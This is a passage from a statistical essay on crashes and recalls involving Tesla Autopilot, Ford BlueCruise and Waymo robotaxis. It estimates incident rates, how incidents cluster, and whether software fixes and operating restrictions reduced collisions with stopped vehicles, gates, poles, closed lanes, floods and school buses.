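The 211 frontal crashes include the collisions with emergency vehicles, but NHTSA does not say how many. They also include other kinds of crashes, such as one in which a Model Y on a Virginia highway struck a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and one in which a Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. Neither 467 nor 211 can therefore replace sixteen in the rate calculated above.

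The frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, suggest that the hazard extended beyond emergency vehicles to many other obstacles that the system missed while the driver was not paying attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of these crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them and for less than 2 seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 crashes for which investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA had selected crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe, so these figures do not describe Autopilot crashes in general.

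NHTSA sent questions to other manufacturers and tested some of their systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a permissive system. For example, steering by hand turned Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centering when the driver steered, then resumed it.

### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

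Tesla filed recall 23V-838 in December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. In the notice, Tesla said that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" but that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

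- larger attention warnings, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot is turned on
- stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic controls off the highway
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention
- an optional setting that makes a steering override turn off cruise control as well as Autosteer

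All five concern how the driver supervises or understands the system, and none improves the system's detection of stopped vehicles. The recall could reduce only the third factor in those crashes.

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on the day it closed the earlier investigation. The agency had found 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they could not identify any difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The override setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

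The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, though it may have reduced it. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA placed 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes after the recall occurred over four and a half months, or between four and five a month. Some of the apparent fall may be real, but the count was preliminary, reports can arrive late, and many cars did not get the update immediately. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison of crash rates. It also asked for monthly Autopilot mileage back to January 2021, which could replace some of the guesswork in the table of rates.

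By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA appears not to have closed it.

### Ford's BlueCruise

Drivers using other companies' systems have also hit stopped vehicles in this way. NHTSA is also investigating comma.ai's openpilot and Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles within nine days in early 2024. One crash killed the driver of a stopped Honda in San Antonio, and the other killed the drivers of two cars in a highway work zone in Philadelphia. Collision Repair Mag reports that neither the Ford drivers nor BlueCruise braked or steered in the moments before impact. None of the struck vehicles the magazine lists was an emergency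 vehicle, but the sequence was much the same as in the Tesla crashes.

NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. It was one of several causes in Philadelphia, where the driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and driving about 27 mph over the limit. NTSB also criticized Ford for a design that allowed such a speed in a work zone. That driver might have crashed in an ordinary car too, but AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the board found even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

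NHTSA's investigation supports the earlier explanation about false alarms. According to IoT World Today, the agency found limits in how well BlueCruise detects stationary vehicles, including possible false detections at long distances when the car is traveling above 62 mph. NHTSA says both fatal crashes happened at night at more than 70 mph.

EVMagz reports that the investigation covers 129,222 Mach-Es. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) refers to four known frontal collisions, two of them fatal. These figures cannot show whether BlueCruise hits stopped vehicles more or less often than Autopilot without the number of miles driven on BlueCruise. CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* described the federal investigations as ongoing in spring 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed its case since.

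### Tesla's reply and the missing human baseline

Tesla's main defense is its overall crash rate. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* reports one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, and one per 1.40 million miles when Tesla's customers drove without it. Part of this gap probably exists because Autopilot is designed for highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in cities.

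The figures also omit many crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives automatic data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla receives no automatic data from some severe crashes because the car has no cellular connection or the impact damages its antenna.

Even a correct overall crash rate would reveal little about crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. If these crashes happen once in 125 million miles, they make up about 4% of crashes at Tesla's reported rate, and eliminating all of them would raise the average only from 4.85 million miles per crash to about 5.05 million.

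A more relevant comparison would be how often unaided drivers hit stopped emergency and maintenance vehicles on the same highways. NHTSA did not publish that rate. It instead asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided each crash. This is a reasonable way to look for a defect, but an attentive driver could also have avoided most crashes in which unaided drivers hit parked fire trucks.

If Americans drove 1 trillion miles a year on controlled-access highways and hit stopped emergency and maintenance vehicles at the rates estimated for Autopilot, there would be about 2,700 to 16,000 such crashes a year. An actual total well below 2,700 would suggest that people using Autopilot were worse at avoiding these vehicles than people driving unaided, and one well above 16,000 would suggest that they were better. The comparison would have to exclude minor scrapes, which might appear in police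 records but would probably never have reached NHTSA's list of sixteen.

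## Robotaxi collisions with a towed truck, a pole, and gates and chains

Robotaxi collisions reveal software mistakes more directly than Autopilot crashes do. Between February 2024 and May 2025, Waymo filed three recalls over collisions that injured nobody. Its cars had hit the same towed pickup twice, a utility pole once, and gates, chains and similar barriers sixteen times.

All of these hazards were rare per mile, but for different reasons. Few tow trucks pull a pickup in the position that caused Waymo's software to err. Poles are common, but a Waymo car hit one only when several things went wrong together. Gates are common too, and Waymo's cars hit them often enough to estimate a rate.

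The recalls covered 444, 672 and 1,212 vehicles. Those numbers reflect the size of the fleet rather than how often the cars collided. Waymo listed 100% of the recalled cars as defective each time because they shared the same faulty software.

### Two cars and one towed truck

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while improperly driving straight along a center turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car was carrying riders, and the damage was minor, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

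An ADS has to predict where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds. Most vehicles move in the direction they point, and a towed vehicle normally lines up behind the one pulling it. Waymo's software incorrectly predicted the motion of this pickup, which did neither. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels at its trailing end pointed to one side, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck.

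Waymo did not publish the predicted path, but an invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose the software predicts that vehicles travel in the direction they point, and the pickup is moving along the lane at 20 mph with its body at 20 degrees to it. The software would predict that the pickup will move about 10 feet sideways in one second, almost the width of a lane, but the pickup would not move sideways at all. If the software predicted that the pickup was about to leave the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi would probably not slow down.

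Waymo called encounters with such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare". The second collision does little to weaken that claim, because both cars hit the same truck. The fleet was driving roughly 27,000 miles a day, or about 190 miles in ten minutes. If such encounters were independent and happened once every 9 million miles, the chance of another within 190 miles would be about 1 in 47,000. The second car met the truck because the two were still in the same part of Phoenix.

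The first collision is little evidence about the conditional failure probability, because nobody would have noticed the truck if the car had avoided it. The next car known to have met the truck was a somewhat fairer test, and it also hit the truck. That would have been unlikely if the software mishandled only one such truck in 100. But the two cars faced almost the same situation, and Waymo did not say whether any others passed the truck safely, so the second collision is only weak evidence about other badly towed vehicles.

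Waymo's driving record is also too short to show how rare these trucks are. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted 7.14 million rider-only miles through October 2023 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, and Waymo reported more than 10 million by February 2024. That suggests about 9 million by January 12, when the last car received the fix. One truck in 9 million miles is consistent with an average anywhere from one per 1.6 million miles to one per 360 million. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would meet anywhere from five trucks every two weeks to one every 20 months. Waymo may have a better estimate, perhaps from searching its recordings for towed vehicles, but it did not publish one.

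How rare a hazard is also depends on how broadly one defines it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists a video of a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree in Phoenix, five months after the pickup collisions. The cause may have been different. Still, a large fleet could meet oddly moving towed objects every day, even if a pickup towed backwards at an angle is exceptionally rare.

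### Four conditions and one pole

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. NHTSA found a video of the crash on YouTube and added it to an investigation opened the week before. The agency was concerned that Waymo's cars had hit several "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

Waymo's explanation involves an unusual combination of circumstances. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold at the same time:

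1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The car's perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. Without such a score, a car might brake for every plastic bag. A pole should get a high score. A hard road edge on the map, such as a curb, could have kept the car away even though the perception system misjudged the pole.

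The table shows how four fairly ordinary conditions can combine into a rare event. It assumes a car passes one pole per mile, and all the probabilities are invented. The last column gives the probability of each condition given that those above it hold.

| Condition | If independent | If they tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Pole in the road, no hard edge on the map | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
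| Low damage score | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Pole in the intended path | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 |
| Nothing else nearby to avoid | 1 in 2 | Almost certain |
| All four, per mile | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20 million |

Alleys are one reason to expect the conditions to occur together. They often have no curb to map, so a pole may stand right beside the driving surface. A car that stops there has to pull close to the side, and there may be no parked cars between it and the pole. A weathered pole against a fence may also be harder to recognize than a metal one on a sidewalk.

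None of the probabilities rises by more than a factor of 2.5, but the collision becomes ten times as common. For a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the rate rises from one collision a year to one every five weeks. Multiplying the probabilities in the middle column would give the wrong collision rate even if each one were estimated correctly.

In the example, the road edge is missing from the map at one pole in 1,000, but the error affects every car that passes that pole until someone corrects the map. If the pole stands beside a popular pickup point, the fleet will keep returning to it.

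Waymo addressed two of the conditions by updating the software to respond better to poles and adding hard road edges near poles to the map. Every car had both updates by June 6, sixteen days after the crash. If each update made its condition ten times less likely, independently of the other, these collisions would become 100 times less likely.

By then the fleet had driven about 20 million rider-only miles. The chance of exactly one such collision over that distance is 37% if the rate is one in 20 million miles, and 9% if it is one in 200 million. This is modest evidence for the higher rate, and it is weaker than the figures suggest because nobody would have made the calculation if the car had not hit the pole. Complex software may have many rare combinations of conditions that lead to a crash. If there were 100, each occurring once in 200 million miles, the fleet would have one of these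 crashes every 2 million miles, or two a week, and each might look like a freak accident.

### Sixteen gates and chains

According to NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* (2024), the agency opened its investigation on May 13, 2024, after 22 reports of unexpected behavior, including 17 crashes. Ten days later, the agency asked Waymo about incidents that included seven collisions with gates or chains between December 4, 2022 and April 25, 2024. Waymo later reported nine more between February 28 and December 11, 2024. None of these 16 collisions caused an injury.

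Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company's internal safety processes had identified these barriers as "an area for improvement" and that software updates were in progress before NHTSA asked. The last of those updates reached the whole fleet between November 7 and December 26, 2024, but Waymo did not decide on a recall until May 1, 2025. Anyone relying on recall notices would have learned about these collisions months after Waymo had deployed the fix.

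Calculating a rate requires the miles driven over roughly the same period. Waymo had driven more than 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The total of 56.7 million through January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* fits with this. Waymo passed its first million only in January 2023, so almost all of the driving came after the first gate collision. Using 50 million miles,

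incident rate = 16 ÷ 50 million = 0.32 per million miles, or one per 3.1 million miles

A test program of 1 million miles would have had a 27% chance of at least one such collision. The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its own crash rates gives a 95% interval of 9 to 26 for the sixteen collisions, the same as for the Autopilot crashes. That is equivalent to 0.18 to 0.52 collisions per million miles.

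At the fleet's current 208 million miles a year, the same rate would give

expected count = 0.32 × 208 ≈ 67 collisions a year

with a range of 38 to 108. Waymo's cars hit a barrier about once every six or seven weeks during 2023 and 2024. If nothing had changed except the mileage, they would now hit one every five or six days.

Sixteen collisions without an injury are reassuring but too few to show that injuries are rare. If one in six such collisions caused an injury, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in sixteen. At 67 collisions a year, that rate would mean about 11 injury crashes. The true rate is probably much lower, since many of these contacts happen at walking speed.

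### Problems with the gate rate

The count of sixteen depends on which contacts Waymo and NHTSA included. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's filing with the agency, describes an automatic gate closing onto a Waymo car's rear side sensors in Tempe, Arizona, in November 2023. That crash is not on NHTSA's list, and it happened before the earliest of Waymo's nine. One could reasonably exclude it because the gate hit the car, but several other reports also involve moving gates.

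Some contacts also take months to appear in the data. In April 2024, a gate arm in Paradise Valley, Arizona, came down on a Waymo car driving through after an SUV had left. According to Platform Aeronaut, Waymo reported the collision that November, after learning that the gate had been damaged. Waymo might never report a similar contact if nobody noticed damage.

On the other hand, some incidents in NHTSA's investigation involved cars with a test driver aboard, and including those in a rate based on rider-only miles would exaggerate it. If two of the sixteen gate collisions involved a test driver, the projection would fall from 67 a year to 58. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) for its monthly mileage in each area, with and without a human supervisor, and for the software version in each incident. With those figures, an analyst could match collisions to miles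 much more closely.

The calculation also covers two years in which the software changed. At least seven of the collisions happened by April 25, 2024, when the fleet had driven about 15 million miles. That rate would have produced 16 more over the next 35 million miles, but there were at most nine. Waymo's updates may already have been lowering the rate. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because a constant rate would put seven or more of the sixteen collisions in the first 15 million miles about 18% of the time. Projecting from the later miles alone would give at most about 53 collisions a year.

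The mix of cities has changed as well. Phoenix and San Francisco accounted for 44 million of the 50 million miles through 2024, but only about half of the miles that Waymo added in the first half of 2026. Some cities have more gated apartment complexes and parking lots than others. Freeway trips would also lower the rate by adding miles with few gates. The number of gated entrances the cars encounter would be a better measure of exposure than miles.

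Gate collisions continued while Waymo deployed the fix and afterward. In December 2024, during the deployment, a gate arm in Los Angeles came down on one of its cars as it followed another vehicle through, according to Platform Aeronaut. Almost the same thing happened in Atlanta in April 2025, when every affected car should have had the update, according to another Platform Aeronaut report. Later that year, Waymo's cars collided with swinging gates in Tempe and Atlanta.

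These examples show that the update did not eliminate gate collisions, but not how much it reduced them. At the old rate, Waymo would have had nearly 40 gate collisions over the roughly 120 million miles it drove in 2025. Someone could test the fix by comparing that figure with the number of gate collisions in that year's crash reports. The reporting rules changed in June 2025, but Waymo explains that companies must still report minor crashes in which only one vehicle is involved or their car strikes an object, so most gate collisions should still be in the data.

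The examples also suggest that "gates and chains" covers more than one fault. A car might fail to detect a chain, or it might detect a gate but not anticipate that the arm will drop after the vehicle in front passes. Grouping these collisions provides enough events to estimate a combined rate, but an update could fix one fault without making the other less common.

### What one, two or sixteen collisions can show

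The next table compares the three recalls, counting the two collisions with the pickup as one occurrence because they involved the same truck. The ranges account only for chance variation.

| | Towed truck | Pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Separate occurrences | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Approximate miles before all cars had the fix | 9 million | 20 million | 50 million |
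| Average miles per occurrence, 95% range | 1.6 to 360 million | 3.6 to 790 million | 1.9 to 5.5 million |
| Expected occurrences in 208 million miles | 0.6 to 129 | 0.3 to 58 | 38 to 108 |

Waymo found out from one crash why its car hit the pole, and it changed the software and map, but one crash was too few to forecast how many more poles the fleet would hit. The high end of the range is 220 times the low end. That is roughly the difference between one such crash every week and one every few years, and an operator would plan very differently for those two rates.

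The two collisions with the pickup show that the failure could repeat under nearly identical conditions, but they give no better estimate of how often badly towed trucks appear than one collision would. Treating them as independent would double the estimated rate and make its uncertainty range much too narrow.

Sixteen gate collisions narrow the range for the collision rate to a factor of about three, which is good enough to plan repairs and decide how urgently to work on a fix. With this many collisions, uncertainty about which ones to count and whether the old rate still applies matters about as much as chance.

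How people learn about an incident also affects what they can infer from it. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* notes that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about 2 million a week. Based on this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the agency concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". Passing a school bus illegally usually causes no damage and requires no crash report, so one known case could easily be one of many.

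The investigation that included the gates and pole began with 22 reports and ended with 367, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed it in July 2025 without further action, citing two of Waymo's recalls and the agency's own analysis of the data. Waymo would be less likely to miss a car hitting a utility pole than one passing a school bus, so the single known pole crash may have been the only one.

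## How shared software clusters incidents and spreads fixes

On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed in the San Francisco Bay Area. All seven ran the same software, so a closure that caused an error in one car was likely to cause the same error in the next, just as two cars had hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. The error could repeat until the crews reopened the lanes or Waymo stopped sending cars there.

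Many human drivers can also make the same mistake, such as entering a closed lane because a sign is missing, but some will notice the cones. By contrast, if Waymo's software mishandles a layout in one city, it can do the same in the next.

### Thirteen events on three days

Waymo's filing with NHTSA for the construction-zone recall, 26E035, lists 13 events on three dates. One happened on April 11 and five on April 19. In all six, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The other seven happened on May 18.

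The 13 events in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 averaged about one every three days. If they had been independent, the busiest day would most likely have had two, and the chance of any day having seven would have been about 1 in 330,000.

The Poisson distribution therefore describes the individual events badly, but it may still describe the groups. In a compound Poisson model, clusters arrive independently at a steady average rate, and each one brings a random number of incidents. If c is the expected number of clusters and X is the number of incidents in a cluster,

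expected count = c × average of X

variance = c × average of X²

variance-to-mean ratio = average of X² ÷ average of X

The variance measures how widely counts spread around their average. When every incident is independent, X is always 1 and the ratio is 1. If each date in the filing is one cluster,

variance-to-mean ratio = (1² + 5² + 7²) ÷ (1 + 5 + 7) = (1 + 25 + 49) ÷ 13 ≈ 5.8

The next table forecasts another 38 days of the same driving. Its last column assumes an average of three clusters, each equally likely to contain one, five or seven events.

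| | Independent events | Clustered events |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 13 | 13 |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| 95% range | 6 to 20 | 0 to 33 |
| Chance of no events | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of 26 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

Clustering makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. If events were independent and continued at the spring rate, the chance of a 30-day month without any would be about 1 in 29,000, so a quiet month would be convincing evidence of improvement. With clusters, the chance is about 9%, so a quiet month might just be luck.

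Clustering also makes the rate less certain. Thirteen independent events are consistent with a true average of 7 to 22, a factor of about three. If those events came in three clusters, they are consistent with an average of 0.6 to 8.8 clusters, or 3 to 38 events, even without counting uncertainty in the average cluster size. The estimate for Waymo's sixteen gate collisions would likewise be too precise if several of them involved the same gate.

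### The worst day

The size of a cluster depends on how many cars reach the trigger before someone stops them. If Waymo put five times as many cars on the same freeways and took just as long to react, seven cars in closed lanes could become 35. If it put the extra cars in new cities instead, it would have more clusters of about the same size. The expected count would rise fivefold either way, but the variance-to-mean ratio would rise to about 29 if the cars were added to the same freeways and stay at 5.8 if they went to new cities.

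A company with one stranded car every three days can manage with a small team, but it needs a much larger one if seven cars may need help on the same night.

### Whether a date is a cluster

Grouping the events by date is an assumption. Waymo did not say whether the five cars on April 19 entered the same construction zone. If two entered one zone and three another, with nothing else in common, the ratio would fall to 4.8. The cars in the April 11 and April 19 events missed the same kind of sign in the same city, and counting those events as one cluster of six would raise the ratio to 6.5.

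The list is also incomplete. Waymo said that its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after considering "these and other events". A committee is more likely to discuss a day with seven incidents than a day with one, so most of the missing events may have been the only ones on their dates. Adding ten such events would reduce the ratio to 3.7, still far from what independence would produce, but three dates are too few to measure clustering precisely.

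### One update for every car

Shared software also lets an operator correct a mistake across a whole fleet, whereas each new generation of human drivers repeats the mistakes of the last. After one incident, engineers can find the cause, change the software and install the change in every car, including cars that never met the hazard. The fleet may therefore stop making a given mistake after making it a few times.

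On January 12, 2026, six vehicles in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). One was an empty Waymo car and the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles. Tickets might have taught those five drivers to stop but would have done little to change anyone else's driving, whereas Waymo could change how thousands of cars behave around school buses by updating their shared software.

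If a fix works completely, the number of repeats depends only on how long it takes to arrive:

expected repeats = incident rate × miles driven before the fix arrives

The hypothetical collision with a horse happens once every 40 million miles, or about five times a year for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. If a fix reached every car eight weeks after the first collision, the fleet would drive 32 million miles in the meantime and have an average of 0.8 more collisions. After the fix, it would have no more of these collisions, however far it drove.

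Waymo would have less time to make the fix if its fleet were larger. At 20 million miles a week, it would expect four repeats in the same eight weeks, and it would need to finish the fix in 11 days to keep the expected number at 0.8.

Fixing problems only after they first appear also takes a long time when there are many of them. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, each occurring once in 200 million miles, and engineers permanently fix each one immediately after it first appears. A fleet that drives 208 million miles a year would have about 65 incidents in the first year, 23 in the second and eight in the third. Without any fixes, it would have 104 every year. The fixes greatly reduce the number of incidents, but each kind of failure still has to occur once before engineers fix it, and some first incidents may be serious.

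The formula also underestimates repeats in the first few hours because it uses the average rate. Just after one car drives into a closed lane, the closure is usually still there and other cars may be on their way. Waymo's committee met the day after seven cars had entered closed lanes, so even a perfect software update would have come too late to prevent that cluster.

### Fixing the failure or avoiding the hazard

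An operator can keep its cars away from the hazard much faster than it can fix their software. The incident rate is the encounter rate multiplied by the probability that a car fails when it encounters the hazard, so lowering either one reduces incidents. A software fix usually lowers the failure probability, while restricting where or when cars drive lowers the encounter rate.

In its flooded-road recall, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive before it had a permanent remedy. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo applied weather and map limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles, which kept them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo was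 still developing the permanent remedy on May 11, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Suppose that without restrictions a car meets such a flood once every 10 million miles and drives into half the floods it meets. Avoiding nine in ten of the floods would reduce incidents from one per 20 million miles to one per 200 million. Making the car stop at nine in ten of the floods it now enters would have the same effect. If Waymo did both, and the two worked independently, the rate would be one per 2 billion miles.

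A restriction and a software fix have different effects when a car meets a flood that the weather controls missed. A restricted car with the old software is as likely as before to drive into the water. If Waymo lifts the restriction without fixing the software, the old incident rate returns in full. A year without flood incidents under the restriction would show that the restriction worked, but almost nothing about how the software handles floods.

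The next table gives the time from the first event in each recall filing to Waymo's response.

| Hazard | First listed event | Days until a restriction | Days until all affected cars had new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | No restriction | 56 |
| Freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | About 9 | 79 |
| Flooded faster roads | April 20, 2026 | Less than 1 | Still in development after 21 |

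Restrictions are expensive, because a robotaxi company loses rides when its cars cannot use freeways or must stop for rain, and they can also be politically awkward. After 19 reported violations, Austin's school district asked Waymo not to operate while children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it had a software fix. Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

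In hindsight, the restriction would have been useful. The January 12 incident happened at about 7:55 a.m., during the hours the district was worried about and eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix.

### Closed lanes after the construction-zone fix

Waymo tried both approaches on freeways. After the April events, it restricted freeway driving until it had added better ways to spot and respond to closures. These measures did not prevent the seven events of May 18, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. By June 29, it had installed software in all its driverless cars meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

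In the fall, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 more times, with eight events between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9, according to Rivers. Waymo had released an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording suggests that the update was meant to make the cars encounter closures less often rather than to improve how they behaved when they did.

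Three events within three days of the update show that it did not eliminate the problem, but little else. If the events were independent, they might suggest that the update had made things worse, because at the earlier rate of eight events in 37 days, three or more in three days would have a chance of about 3%. But if the three cars entered the same closure, the events amount to one cluster, and one cluster in three days would not be surprising.

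The dates of the fall events are slightly uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that, according to California officials, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. If these were different from the three cars of November 9, at least six of the 11 events came in two groups of three.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's permit to operate in the state, banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite Waymo's earlier corrective actions. The department also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol officers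 while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. This was the second halt to its freeway rides in the state in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In the closed-lane recall that followed, 26E086, the interim remedy was to keep all 4,488 vehicles off freeways.

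Waymo listed 13 events in 38 days in the spring, before the summer fix, and 11 in 40 days in the fall, after it. The underlying rate could easily have halved or doubled despite these similar counts, because clustering makes both so variable. The number of freeway miles in each period would also affect the comparison, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring.

The 14 weeks between the return to freeways on June 25 and the start of October may be more informative. At the spring rate, Waymo would have expected about eight clusters in those weeks, and the chance of none would have been about 1 in 2,000. The spring rate is probably too high, because the 38 days it is based on begin and end with an event, but even at a third of that rate the chance would be only about 8%. If there were no events in those weeks, the fix probably helped at first and then something changed in the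 fall, perhaps a new software release, new freeways or a different way of marking closures. But October 1 may just be the date from which Waymo counted events for the new recall.

### The same defect or a new one

Whether the fall events show that the summer fix failed depends on what counts as the same defect. The hazard was much the same. In May, cars drove between cones into lanes under construction, and in November, three cars entered lanes that crews had marked with cones. Waymo said the new recall covers unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

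The later events could still have a different cause. In its summer filing, Waymo attributed the problem to cars that failed to recognize construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. An update could correct that priority without fixing a separate weakness in recognizing cones at night. The summer recall also covered only Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, while the November recall includes the sixth generation, so some of the later events may have involved cars that the summer recall did not cover.

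An engineer needs to know the cause of an incident, because fixing the wrong fault achieves nothing. But for forecasting how many cars will enter closed lanes, the cause matters less than whether the rate across all causes has fallen. A construction worker is in the same danger whatever the cause. A company that treats every new cause as a new defect could report many successful fixes while incidents continued at the same rate.

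### School buses after the fix

Waymo's school-bus recall, 25E084, addressed a fault introduced by a software change. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo said in its NHTSA filing that it knew of 12 citations for this behavior, all between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and of no collisions.

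At the time, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, and the fix took eight weeks from the first known event to reach every affected car. The same delay would have brought about 24 citations at today's 4 million miles a week, and about 120 at 20 million. The actual number of violations was probably higher than the 12 cited, because the first known event did not lead to a citation.

As with Tesla's Autopilot recall, NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's remedy worked. Its query, RQ26006, will also look at what caused the incidents that followed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the opening document, in which NHTSA reports "a large number" of incidents, "a majority" of them after Waymo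 finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025. NHTSA kept the totals confidential.

This does not prove that the fix failed, because most of the driving also happened after the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles. From then until the query opened, the fleet drove roughly 190 million miles, perhaps 140 million of them during school terms. The next table shows what different majorities would imply if NHTSA counted incidents over both full periods.

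| Share of incidents after the fix | Rate after the fix, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 51% | 13% |
| 75% | 39% |
| 90% | 116% |

If just over half of the violations came after the fix, that would mean the fix had prevented almost nine in ten violations, while a share of 90% would mean it had prevented none. If NHTSA stopped counting before November 2026, its count covers fewer miles after the fix, and any given share would imply a smaller improvement. Reporting may also have changed. Some of Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, and people were probably watching Waymo's cars more closely once the violations were in the news.

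Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. At the old rate, it would have received about 50 during school terms, so this would be strong evidence of improvement if police and school districts were still issuing citations as readily as before. Waymo's statement does not rule out that its cars passed buses without being caught.

The January 12 incident may have had a different cause from the problem the recall addressed. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a remote agent whether the bus was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, but they suggest that the recall remedy could not have prevented the incident, because the remedy changed how the software weighed blocking a bus, and here the software acted on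 a person's wrong answer.

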